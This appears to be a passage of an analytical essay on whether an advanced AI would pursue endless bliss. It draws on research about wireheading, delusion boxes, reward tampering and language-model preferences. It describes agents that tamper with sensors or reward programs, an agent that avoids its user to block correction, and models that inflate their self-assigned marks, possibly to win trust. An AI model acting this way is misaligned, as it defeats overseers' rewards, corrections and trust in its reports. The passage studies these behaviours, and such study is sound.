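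The function made of ones and zeros is contrived, and it's fair to object that nobody would build a mind with it. But a taste for variety needs only a function that marks down repeats, as in the example of the favourite song. A trader with this taste pays three pence for three changes of fruit, much as people pay for a different lunch each day, so it isn't being cheated. The money pump proves that the trader is foolish only if an apple is worth the same to it whatever came before, and the debate about boredom is about whether a mind values things that way.

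Bales says the theory yields predictions only if we limit the utility functions that advanced AI could plausibly have. One could study what current training methods produce, or argue that simple functions are more likely because they are easier to compute. A function that scores each moment by its pleasure and ignores history is simple, and a mind that had it would have no reason to avoid repeating experiences. But this prediction comes from the assumption about the function, and the coherence argument adds little.

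### A summary or a mechanism

If someone always picks tea over coffee and coffee over water, an observer can summarise her preferences by assigning the drinks the numbers 3, 2 and 1, without supposing that she has those numbers in her head. A typical chess program, in contrast, chooses its moves by calculating such numbers. Bales discusses only the weaker claim, that an AI would act as if it were maximising utility, because whether it also calculates utilities doesn't matter for predicting its choices.

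The argument for endless bliss often needs the utility function to be a mechanism inside the mind. Menezes's machine can edit its utility function only if the function is stored somewhere, and the woman in the café has no stored function to edit. A mind that searches for its best possible state also needs some way to score states it has never been in, but a summary of its past choices covers only the options it has already been offered. Evidence that a system chooses consistently is therefore weak evidence that it could find a best state or tamper with its own scores.

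### Evidence from language models

Nobody writes a utility function into a language model, yet a utility function can fit the model's choices surprisingly well. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed a model two descriptions at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They repeated each question several times, in both orders, to estimate the probability that the model would choose one event over the other.

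They then fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness. Each event has an average utility and a spread, and the chance of choosing one event over another depends on the gap between their averages relative to their spreads. For example, if two events have averages of 2 and 1 and both have a standard deviation of 1, the model should choose the first about 76% of the time.

The larger models were more consistent. Preference cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, made up less than 1% of the triples that Mazeika and colleagues sampled from the largest models, whereas random choices would give 25%. As models grew, the fitted utilities also predicted more of the remaining choices, and the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its prizes. Bales describes the opposite pattern in animals and people. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures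 in which their strongest preferences had reversed, which is some evidence against the idea that a capable system would readily rewrite its own goals. But these ratings concerned hypothetical futures, and the study did not find models actively resisting changes.

The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. So the utilities helped predict a model's answers, but even the most consistent models often named something else.

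The method probably makes the models look somewhat more orderly than they are. A model with no view about parrots still has to answer A or B, so the test cannot properly show whether its preferences are complete. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, averaging over both orders makes it look indifferent, even though it contradicts itself each time the order changes.

One of the study's results also points to a possible money pump. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum up to five years later. The main analysis left out any model whose answers didn't give a consistent curve. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply over the first months of waiting and more slowly after that. Suppose an agent divides any sum by 1 plus half the number of months it must wait. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,200 next month, because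 the $1,200 is worth only $800 to it. But it prefers $1,200 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve, because it values them today at $160 and $143. It would pay a small fee today to swap the earlier sum for the later one, and after twelve months it would pay another fee to swap back. Nobody tried this on GPT-4o, and it would work only if the model discounted the same way each time.

Other work finds that a model's preferences can depend on how researchers ask. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what models said they liked with what they chose in a virtual environment. The two agreed much better in some models and conditions than in others, and the models' answers to a wellbeing questionnaire changed when the researchers altered the prompts without changing their meaning. (Even stable preferences wouldn't establish that a model feels anything.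 Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, argues that current tests do not properly separate preferences from pleasant or unpleasant states.)

The evidence so far is about choices. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked inside the model for something that produces them. They had two models, Gemma-3-27B and the much larger Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between pairs of tasks, such as a maths problem and a short story, and used the choices to fit a utility for each of 6,000 tasks. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts a task's utility from the numbers passing through the network. On tasks the probe hadn't seen, its predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

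The probe identifies a direction in which Gemma's internal state shifts when it reads a task it prefers. For 150 pairs of tasks, Gilg and colleagues pushed Gemma's state along this direction while it read one task and against it while it read the other. Gemma chose the first task about 1% or about 99% of the time, depending on which way they pushed. Pushing equally hard in a random direction had no effect. They chose the strongest push after seeing the results, so the exact figures are exploratory, but a change that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

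The same method barely worked in Qwen, where the best result was a change of 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Steering up to forty times more strongly never produced a change of more than 17 points. The Qwen trial used only ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen sends each piece of text through only some of its parts, which may make this kind of steering less effective. Still, the probe predicted Qwen's utilities more accurately than Gemma's, so reading a utility out of a network doesn't show that the network uses it to choose.

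Even Gemma doesn't seem to depend on one internal score. When Gilg and colleagues removed the direction, 98 to 99% of Gemma's choices stayed the same, while removing a random direction changed as many as a quarter of them. They suggest that the choice is spread over many other directions, though removing just one may also be too small a change to matter. Altering this internal quantity can therefore control Gemma's choices, but they don't normally depend on it alone, so it is some way from being a single number that a mind could raise to its maximum.

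It is also unclear whose utility function the researchers measured. By default, the probe gave harmful tasks much lower scores than harmless ones. When the researchers prompted Gemma to play an evil character, the probe gave the harmful tasks higher scores, and the character's utilities correlated slightly negatively with the default assistant's. A single network can apparently produce several sets of preferences, so a question about its best state may have no answer unless we specify which character it is playing.

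### What would the function rate?

Even if a mind stored a consistent utility function, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that the function could favour almost anything, however intelligent the mind. The thesis is a reply to the objection that a very intelligent mind would see that replaying one blissful experience forever is pointless.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach a goal. He draws on David Hume's view that beliefs don't move anyone to act without a desire, though he thinks the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares normally about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit regards this as irrational, but the man might still be a brilliant planner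 who schedules all his operations for Tuesdays. In the same way, a mind could know that people find endless repetition pointless without sharing their dislike of it.

Bostrom allows for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. A mind that found thinking an obstacle to bliss might be similar. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, looks for weaknesses in that framework from four directions, including the messiness of human motivation and moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. If understanding those facts were enough to motivate any mind, intelligence might limit which goals a mind could keep. Bostrom answers that a mind could be superb at planning and still lack whatever ability it needs to grasp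 such facts fully.

Intelligence alone neither stops a mind from repeating its best states nor leads it to do so. Bostrom suggests three ways to predict what an artificial mind will want. We can consider what its designers intended, if they were competent enough to build what they intended, or what it inherited, if it was copied from a human brain. We can also work out what would be useful for almost any goal, such as staying in existence, but this predicts only the means a mind will want, not whether its final goal is bliss.

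Language models don't fit neatly into any of these, though inheritance seems closest. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, and suspect this is because the models learned from much the same text. People wrote most of that text, so a model may well have picked up their views about boredom too, whether or not its makers wanted it to.

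## Would it want pleasant inner states or changes in the world?

Suppose an agent makes cups in a pottery. Some of the clay cracks, so the agent finishes 0.6 cups per step on average. A camera is pointed at the shelf, and a small program gives the agent a reward of 1 for each cup. If the agent enters a box in the corner, it sees a reward of 1 at every step but makes no cups.

Over 100 steps, working produces 60 cups and a total reward of 60, while being in the box produces no cups and a total reward of 100. An agent that maximises the reward it receives goes into the box. An agent whose utility is the number of cups really made scores the box at 0 and work at 60, so it keeps working. The two agents can be equally intelligent and know the same facts about the box. The cup-counting agent can predict that it would see a reward of 1 in the box, but seeing that reward adds nothing to its utility.

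### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, analysed an agent whose observations all pass through what they call a delusion box before reaching it. At each step the agent acts in the world and also writes a program for the box, which can leave the observations alone or replace them with anything the agent likes. The box stands for any way an agent might control its own senses, such as rewiring a sensor.

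They offered the box to four imaginary agents modelled on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations. No real computer could run these agents in full. The four agents learn and plan in the same way and differ only in what they count as success and how they weigh the future.

The reward-maximising agent sets the box to show 1 forever once it is confident enough that it has such a box. Let P be the probability that it does, and suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.6 per step. Using the box is worth at least P per step, even if the attempt yields nothing when there is no box. Leaving it alone is worth at most 0.6P + (1 − P), because for all the agent knows, honest work might yield as much as 1 if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box once P is greater than 1/(2 − 0.6), or about 71%. This threshold is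 cautious, since 60% is enough if the agent already knows that work yields 0.6 in either case.

The goal-seeking agent receives a utility of 1, once only, when its observations show that it has reached its goal. Each step of delay halves the value of that utility. Suppose the goal is to have ten cups on a shelf. Putting them there takes about 17 steps, but the box can show the agent a full shelf in one. The 16 extra steps halve the value 16 times, so the box is the better choice even if the agent gives it only a 1 in 65,000 chance of working. So even an agent with no interest in reward, like this one, can end up in the box. This happens because its utility depends only on what it observes, although its designers wanted the cups to be on an actual shelf.

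The prediction-seeking agent gets 1 point each time it correctly predicts its next observation. The way clay cracks is hard to predict, so the agent programs the box to show it the same thing at every step, and its predictions are correct from then on.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible explanations of its world as it can. It learns nothing about the world from a picture it made itself, so it won't keep using the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that this kind of agent may be the best basis for a general AI. But it would make cups only as long as it could learn something from them. Some versions can also get stuck. In one experiment in *AIXIjs*, two knowledge-seekers that sought unpredictable observations kept watching a source of random noise, while a third, which measured how much its beliefs would change, explored normally.

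Ring and Orseau compare the reward maximiser's use of the box to human drug use, except that the agent can think as clearly as before. It has to fake only the reward, so it can still see the pottery and reason about it. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see what is really there.

So far nothing can harm an agent that uses the box, but Ring and Orseau next let the world rewrite the agents' programs. In their simplest case, the world can turn the reward maximiser into a simpleton that always sets its box to show 0. The agent then receives 1 at every step for exactly as long as its program stays intact, so its best plan is the same as a pure survival agent's. The prediction-seeker faces a dilemma, because watching for danger means taking in observations that it may fail to predict. The goal-seeker might look for a safe place first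 and use the box there. These are informal arguments about special cases, but they make it doubtful that a mind with a perfect reward would sit still.

### The box in a grid world

The wireheading demonstration in *AIXIjs* shows a reward maximiser abandoning its intended task to alter its own sensors. The agent begins by searching a grid for the tile that dispenses reward. Its planner looks six steps ahead, so the agent behaves normally while the tile that alters its sensors is further away than that. Once that tile is within six steps, the agent stops searching and walks straight to it.

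The agent had not yet used the tile, so habit can't explain the walk. Its planner predicted how the tile would change later readings and added them up. Anyone who watched only the early part of the run would have judged the agent well behaved.

After the change, every observation carries the maximum reward whatever the agent does ("every action is bliss", as a caption in the thesis puts it). All its options tie, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them or to cling to one favourite state. In the pottery, it might even go on making cups if its tie-breaking rule happened to pick that action.

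### Scoring the world instead of the reading

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) proposed agents that receive no reward signal, so they have none to take control of. Such an agent instead applies a utility function to its history of actions and observations. In the pottery, the function might count the cups in the camera's pictures.

That function would count pictures of cups shown inside a box as real cups, just as the goal-seeking agent does. But the history also contains the agent's own actions, including the step into the box, so a better function could give 0 to every cup seen after that step. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* shows that a function of the whole history can always prevent this kind of tampering, provided that some fixed plan reliably does the task. The function gives a reward only if the agent has followed the plan exactly. In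 one small grid world, the plan is to take one step up, one step right and then stand still. A designer who could write such a function wouldn't need an agent that searches for its own plan. In practice, the designer has to write a function that distinguishes real cups from fakes without a list of all the ways to fake them.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested scoring the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. An agent that steps into the box knows it has done so. Its model of the pottery contains no new cups, whatever the box shows, so it scores the box at 0.

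This requires an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this but argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. That is a fair reply for mistakes about ordinary objects, but an agent could have an excellent model of an ordinary material like clay and still be wrong about its own sensors.

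The scoring program also has to read the model correctly. Suppose the agent stores 90% confidence that a cup is real as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and further training reverses the order, so the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9). A program that still reads the first number will treat the cup as probably fake. In a large neural network, the designers may not even know where the model represents cups.

### Learning what to value

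A cup is fairly easy to define, but a utility function for something like making people happy is much harder to write. Dewey therefore also described a value learner, which starts with many candidate utility functions and updates its confidence in each as it gets evidence. *Value learners and wireheading* examines whether such an agent might wirehead by arranging its evidence to favour a function that is easy to satisfy. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when some types of agents have a motive to do this, and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that does not.

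Everitt and Hutter give a numerical example of the problem in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. A chess agent assigns a probability of two-thirds to its judge wanting it to win and one-third to the judge wanting it to lose. It can keep the game level or lose, and it can make its sensor report anything. A level game is worth 0 in either case. A loss is worth −1 if the judge wants wins and 1 if the judge wants losses.

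A simple value learner treats reward as evidence of what its judge values. It loses on purpose and fixes its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only a judge who likes losses would award 1 for a loss, so the agent becomes certain that it has such a judge and scores its defeat at 1. Its goal was to do the right thing, not to get reward for its own sake, but it chose the evidence that determined what it believed was right.

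Everitt and Hutter prevent this with a rule. The agent predicts what its sensor will report and what the judge would award, given its present uncertainty about the judge, and it may take only actions for which the two predictions match. After a rigged loss the sensor is certain to report 1, but the agent thinks there is only a one-third chance that the judge would award 1, so the rule forbids rigging. Among the permitted actions, losing is worth (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3 and a level game is worth 0, so the agent doesn't lose on purpose.

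The agent can still learn under this rule. Everitt and Hutter give the example of looking for milk in the fridge. Deciding to open the fridge shouldn't change your estimate of the chance that there is milk inside, but seeing milk should. Rigging the sensor is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of you. In the pottery, the rule would keep a value learner out of the box, because the learner expects the box to show 1 but doubts that its employer would award 1 to an agent that makes nothing.

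They also tried the rule in a toy program with 20 states, ten candidate utility functions and rewards from −3 to 3. A reward maximiser always picked a state in which the sensor was stuck at 3. Under most settings, the agent with the rule could choose only states with accurate sensors.

The proof covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences for later work. The proof also requires the two predictions to agree whenever the sensor is accurate, and they had no robust way to guarantee that. They add that some utility functions may assign high utility to self-delusion itself. If the potter came to believe that its employer really wanted it to see high numbers, the rule would allow it to enter the box.

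*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes a related design, in which the employer's wishes are a fixed fact that the agent can discover but can't change. Forging a message from the employer would be pointless, because it wouldn't change what she wants. The agent has a reason only to get better evidence of her wishes, though it might do so by unwelcome means, such as forcefully interrogating her. The agent also relies on its designer's account of how her words relate to her wishes. It can't check that account because it never observes her wishes directly, and a mistake in the account could lead it to dismiss a genuine correction.

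### Judging a change of goals by the current goals

The potter could also leave its camera alone and rewrite the program that turns pictures into rewards, so that every picture scores 1. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, met this problem when he designed agents that could change any part of their own code. In his solution, an agent scores each possible future with the program it has now. The future in which the potter rewrites its program contains no cups, so the present program scores it at 0, even though the new program would give every picture a 1.

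Hibbard (2012) reports Schmidhuber's conclusion that such agents would not change their utility function in any way incompatible with their current one. For the same reason, Menezes's machine would not rewrite its goal if it judged the change by its existing goal.

An agent that guards its goals may guard mistaken ones too. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a grid world in which the agent should push diamonds into a goal area, but its initial program mistakenly pays for rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also stand on tiles that change what rocks and diamonds pay. Three designs behave differently here:

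- A standard reward maximiser changes the program so that both rocks and diamonds pay, and collects both.
- An agent that uses its present program, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that uses its present program, but plans as if the program will never change, has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles. It ends up collecting diamonds, as intended.

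Omohundro's argument that minds will protect their goals therefore applies only to agents that consider the effects of a change in their goals when they plan, which not every competent design does.

Schmidhuber's solution also depends on what the agent's present program gives points for. The agent has no reason to rewrite the program if it gives points for cups, but does if it gives points for high readings from whatever program is running later. If other people can read the program, the agent might also rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate.

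The solution also does nothing about false pictures. If the present program counts cups in the camera's view, it will count the imaginary cups that the box displays. Everitt and his colleagues therefore suggest combining this solution with Hibbard's, so that the agent uses its present program to score its beliefs about the world. Under their assumptions, the combined agent has no reason to tamper with either the program or its inputs, though somebody still has to write a program that rewards the right things.

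### Do trained systems come to want reward?

In all these designs, someone has specified what the agent maximises or how it should find out. Developers of trained systems specify only a reward and a training method, and the resulting system may want something other than that reward.

Many writers have expected capable systems trained on reward to seek reward itself. *Delusion Box*, a short reference entry, notes that Yudkowsky argued before Ring and Orseau that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* says that people can easily see how such tricks would raise reward, and that there is no reason in principle why an advanced learner designed to maximise reward couldn't see this too. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets reinforcement learners aside on the grounds that they may hijack their own reward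 function and may never become superintelligent. It instead discusses future systems whose utility functions rate states of affairs.

These arguments concern agents defined as reward maximisers. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner questions whether training produces such agents. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, it would choose receiving the reward without eating pizza over eating pizza without the reward. An agent can meet this definition without having any explicit idea of reward.

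Turner argues from what reward does during training. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods, the agent tries an action and the training program compares the reward with a baseline, often a running average of past rewards. The program then adjusts the network to make the action more likely if the reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below. Reward can therefore shape the agent's habits without the agent learning to want it.

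Suppose the potter has trained until its average reward is 0.6. Training has strengthened its habits of shaping clay but not a habit of entering the box, because it has never been in there. If it wanders in during training, it receives 1, which is 0.4 above average, and it becomes more likely to enter again. After enough visits its average reward is 1, further visits strengthen nothing, and it hardly ever makes a cup. So whether the potter keeps making cups or stays in the box might depend on what it happened to try. If it already cared about cups and understood what a visit would do to it, it would have a good reason to stay out, much as a parent has a good reason not to try heroin.

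Turner added a note in 2023 that limits his argument to methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust behaviour without learning a model of the world. Critics reply that other methods learn such a model, including its rewards, and use it to choose or practise actions. Dreamer is a well-known example. The agent in AIXIjs also plans with a model, and it headed for the sensor tile before any visit could have formed a habit. An agent like this can be attracted to the box without having been in it, as long as its model correctly predicts what it would see there.

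Researchers could also favour reward-seeking without meaning to, because they keep the training methods that score well. In the discussion of *Reward is the optimization target of capabilities*, one participant recalled concluding that this pressure was probably too weak to produce systems that care about reward, but nobody there reported a measurement that would settle the question.

It also matters whether the agent is still learning. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes between learning from feedback and acting on what one has learned. If developers stop training a system before they release it, the released system only acts on what it has already learned. A potter whose training had ended could enter the box by accident and receive a reward of 1, but its habits wouldn't change. People learn and act at the same time, so a single visit could start a habit in them, as it could in a machine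 that keeps learning after release.

Turner seems right that training on reward doesn't by itself make reward the agent's goal, but he hasn't ruled out that it could become the goal. An agent that wanted high reward for its own sake would do well in almost any training task, so training would rarely remove that desire once it appeared.

### Language models that mark their own work

In November 2025, Africa and Ting put language models in much the same position as a potter that finds the box during training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with REINFORCE on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

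In one condition, the model answered a prompt, gave its answer a mark between 0 and 1, and received that mark as its reward. A second condition differed only in that the reward came from an outside score. In a third, the model didn't mark itself.

When summarising, models that set their own reward marked their work about 0.92 above the outside score on average. Models whose marks didn't affect their reward still marked themselves about 0.55 too high, so control over the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation. The 0.55 may exaggerate how overconfident the models were, because the outside score measured how far a summary's wording overlapped with a reference summary, and a good summary can use different words. For film reviews, the marks were about 0.20 too high when the models set their own reward, and close to accurate or too low when they didn't.

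The training method helps explain why Llama's summaries were so poor when it set its own reward. Africa and Ting updated the model on its answer and its mark together, so a mark of 1 strengthened whatever answer came before it, good or bad.

The results show that models learn to inflate their marks when doing so increases their reward, but not that the models wanted reward. A model that had only learned a habit of writing high marks would have produced the same numbers. To tell the two apart, researchers could change the rules after training so that low marks brought more reward, tell the model about the change, and see what it did before any further training. A model that wanted reward should switch to low marks at once, while one acting from habit would keep writing high marks. Africa and Ting didn't try this. Metoyer's later experiment with the reset button is another reason not to assume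 that they would have found a reward-seeker.

Removing the mark from the reward prevented most of the extra inflation. Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough for more capable models, which might realise that high marks affect whether people trust and deploy them. Such a model could inflate its marks to serve some other goal, without caring about reward.

### Which designs aim at bliss?

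In the table, the potter has 100 steps to spend, and the box can show the potter anything. The pottery and the box are the same in every row.

| What the potter maximises | Score for working | Score for the box | Does it enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward received | 60 | 100 | Yes |
| Cups in its camera's pictures | 60 | As many as the box can show | Yes |
| Correct predictions | Below 100 | Close to 100 | Yes |
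| Knowledge of the world | Whatever it can learn | Almost nothing | Not for long |
| Cups in its model of the pottery | 60 | 0 | No, if the model is accurate |
| Its own pleasure | Depends on how it feels at work | Depends on how it feels in the box | Only if the box feels better |

A reward maximiser aims only at a number. To build a mind that seeks bliss, a designer would have to make the utility function count the feeling itself. The mind's feelings are part of the world, so this is the same kind of design as the cup-counter, with pleasure in place of cups.

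A mind that aims to maximise its own pleasure would refuse a box that only displayed a high happiness score, for the same reason that a mind that aims to maximise the number of cups would refuse pictures of cups. But it would enter a box that really made it feel wonderful, even if everything it saw inside were false. Everitt and Hutter compare the choice between reward and utility to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers pleasant delusions. They expect a reward maximiser to enter the machine and a utility agent to stay outside. That is true of a utility agent that counts cups or chess wins, but one that counts its own pleasure would also enter.

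## Would it repeat its best experience or look for new ones?

A mind that maximises its own pleasure, in a box that can make it feel wonderful, still has to choose what to feel. It could replay the best experience it has had, or try a new one that might be better but will probably be worse. Every agent that doesn't know what all its options are worth faces this trade-off between exploitation and exploration.

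### Yudkowsky's argument

*In Praise of Boredom* gives an evolutionary explanation for human boredom. Our ancestors did better if they sometimes tried unfamiliar things, so humans evolved an emotion that pushed them to do it. Novelty began as a means to other ends, but people now want it for its own sake.

Yudkowsky thinks people want novelty in only some activities. Nobody wants to get bored with breathing, and scientists don't want to get bored with changing their beliefs in response to new evidence. The activities people want to vary lie between these extremes. Playing the same level of Super Mario Brothers forever would be dull, even with slightly different colours each time, because the player would have nothing left to learn.

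An ideal optimiser would have to explore too, but Yudkowsky says it would not need boredom to do so. It would search hard at first, then devote more and more of its resources to the best thing it had found. He imagines aliens who lack our taste for novelty and spend all their time on the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever discovered, while machines that feel nothing might search for a better game.

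In a later interview he applied the idea to the whole universe. He described an AI that has every human value except boredom. It would take the stars apart for raw materials and build civilisations full of minds that all have the most exciting experience possible, over and over. One reader asked whether a best moment exists at all and whether an AI could ever be sure it had found it.

A comment under *Value is Fragile*, apparently by Yudkowsky, gives an evolved alien species a medium chance of having a human kind of boredom and a paperclip maximiser a low one. These are rough guesses, and another commenter complained that they came without supporting arguments.

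### When one more try is worth it

Suppose a mind knows an experience worth 10 per period. An untried experience has a 1% chance of being worth 20 and is otherwise worth 0. The mind can try it for one period and then stay with whichever is better.

The expected loss from a single try is 9.9, because there is a 99% chance that the mind gets 0 instead of 10 for that period. There is also a 1% chance that it gains an extra 10 in every period it has left, including the current one, which is worth an average of 0.1 per period. The expected gain is 5 with 50 periods left and 100 with 1,000 left, so the mind should try only in the second case. The gain equals the loss at 99 periods, so a single try is worthwhile only if more than 99 remain.

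Now give the mind 1,000 periods and plenty of untried experiences of this kind. Its best plan is to keep trying new ones until it finds one worth 20 or has only 99 periods left. On average it succeeds on about the hundredth try and repeats that experience for the other 900 periods. Its expected total is about 18,000, compared with 10,000 if it never explores. This is the pattern that Yudkowsky predicts. (He wonders whether people tolerate repetition better as they age because they have less time left to use what they discover.)

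Once the mind has had an experience worth 20 and knows that nothing can be worth more, it can't gain by exploring. Trying something new would yield 19.8 less, on average, than repeating that experience.

But the mind may not know this. Suppose it thinks that an untried experience has a one-in-a-million chance of being worth 40. Trying it is then worthwhile if at least a million periods remain, and a mind that expects to last for billions of years has far more than that. A very small doubt can therefore keep a long-lived mind exploring, which weakens the claim that such a mind would repeat itself for as long as it lasts. However, after ten million failed tries, the mind should probably lower its estimate of the chance, which may eventually become too small to justify another try.

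The choice also depends on how much the mind cares about later periods. Suppose each period of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. Having the known experience forever is then worth 100. Trying the new one first is worth (0.01 × 200) + (0.99 × 90) = 91.1, so this mind would never explore, even if it were immortal.

### Adding a taste for novelty

So far, each repeat has been worth as much as the last, but a utility function can also assign less value to each repeat, as in the example of the favourite song. Suppose an experience is worth 10 the first time and each repeat is worth 90% as much as the time before. The next four turns would be worth 9, 8.1, 7.29 and 6.56, so the mind would switch to an alternative worth 7 on the fifth turn.

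A mind can switch between experiences without exploring new ones. If experiences recover their value after a rest, it could rotate through thirty favourites, one a day, and never look for a thirty-first. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* similarly suggested that eating strawberries every six months may never match the first time, but needn't keep getting worse. Yudkowsky's kind of novelty is more demanding because it requires learning, and a mind would eventually have nothing more to learn from thirty familiar experiences. To keep it discovering things, a designer would have to include discovery itself in its utility function, or build it to lose interest in goals it had achieved.

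A mind that seeks novelty also needs a rule for what counts as new. Yudkowsky describes aliens who find a video game new whenever a few pixels change shade. They could dislike repetition intensely and still spend eternity playing what a human would call the same level. *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?* likewise predicts that if an AI did get bored, it would be bored by different things than people are.

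### How much novelty do people want?

The economist Robin Hanson, who then wrote for the same blog as Yudkowsky, doubted that humans in general are like this. In a comment on *In Praise of Boredom*, he pointed out that plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, as long as they keep getting money, status and sex. When they do want something new, such as a car every year or a promotion every two, he thinks they want it as a sign of status rather than because they expect to learn anything from it.

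One commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that such lives look repetitive only from a distance, and asked whether these people eat the same food every day or see the same film every time they go to the cinema. Another commenter brought up people who play the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that these players may notice finer details each time, and that human opponents make every race different. But if watching the same film again can count as novelty, as one defender suggested, it's hard to see what evidence could show that people don't need novelty.

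The boredom experiments by Geana and colleagues count somewhat against Hanson. Their students gave up easy points to leave games they had mastered, and it's hard to see how that could have gained them status. But a laboratory game is very different from a career, and Hanson may well be right that many people need much less novelty than Yudkowsky does. If so, a mind content to repeat itself would be less alien than Yudkowsky suggests.

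It is also hard to tell whether people value novelty for its own sake, because their pleasures fade. A woman who knew for certain that no undiscovered song was better than her favourite would probably still want to hear other songs, but perhaps only because her favourite had gone stale. A clean test would need people whose pleasures don't fade, so Yudkowsky's claim that novelty is a terminal value for humans is plausible but unproven.

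### Would any capable mind get bored?

Tim Tyler, a frequent online critic of Yudkowsky, regards boredom as useful to almost any mind with a goal. A mind searching a large space of possibilities does badly if it keeps sampling the same part. In a comment on *In Praise of Boredom*, he argues that the paperclip maximiser settles into repetition only because it has finished searching. He also imagines a gold-mining machine that would get bored with scientific research that brought in no gold, but not with digging holes.

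The gold-mining example supports much of Yudkowsky's case. If boredom lasts only while searching is useful, a machine that has found its best experience will no longer get bored and will repeat it. The two men disagree about whether to call this boredom and how bleak the result would be, but they predict much the same behaviour. How long the machine would search first remains an open question.

Boredom isn't always a good guide, even during a search. A professional poker player may have to keep playing the best strategy known through a year-long losing streak, however tedious it gets.

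Another critic argues that human boredom approximates the best way to explore, and that a superintelligence would have a better version of it. The critic bases this on the Lévy flight, an efficient search pattern of many short moves and an occasional very long one. Fruit flies and coast guards are supposed to use it, and it works well under some conditions, for example when targets are rare and the searcher can't see them from far away. But a search pattern is only useful during a search, and a mind that has found what it wants may have no reason to keep looking, just as a lifeboat crew goes home once it has found the missing sailor.

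A commenter on *Value is Fragile* suggests that evolution may more easily produce a mind that explores forever than one that explores for a while and then stops, since stopping needs an extra mechanism. That may well be true of simple creatures, but it's less persuasive for a mind that can do the arithmetic above, because the same calculation that leads it to explore later leads it to stop.

The philosopher Andreas Elpidorou argues in Scientific American's *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?* that future autonomous machines will likely experience something akin to human boredom, though he says it would be foolish to claim that they must. He defines boredom by its function, which is to alert an agent that its situation falls short of its expectations and push it to do something else. A learner without boredom might be endlessly amused by one stimulus or learn the same fact repeatedly. AI researchers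 already try to build such mechanisms into learning machines, and on Elpidorou's definition a machine with one can be bored. He worries about how a bored machine would react, because bored people have set forests on fire and given themselves electric shocks.

This argument has trouble with endless bliss. A mind replaying the experience it rates highest is getting exactly what it wants, so nothing sets off the alarm. Endless amusement is a failure only for a mind that wants something else, such as to learn.

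The definition also weakens the worry about misbehaviour. A few lines of code that send a robot to another room when its predictions stop improving would roughly meet the definition, and there is little reason to expect such code to make the robot burn down a forest. Bored people do such things partly because boredom feels bad, and the definition doesn't require a machine's boredom to feel like anything.

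### Calculating what information is worth

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to arguments like these in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that a mind with no interest in new things would do badly. But they think a mind could get the same benefit by calculating the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do if it learns something before it chooses.

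The mind with 50 periods left shouldn't use one of them on the untried experience. But suppose a guide could tell it whether the experience is worth 20. A yes has a 1% chance and would add 10 in each of the 50 periods, so the guide's answer is worth 5. The mind should give up anything worth less than 5 to hear it, whether or not it is curious.

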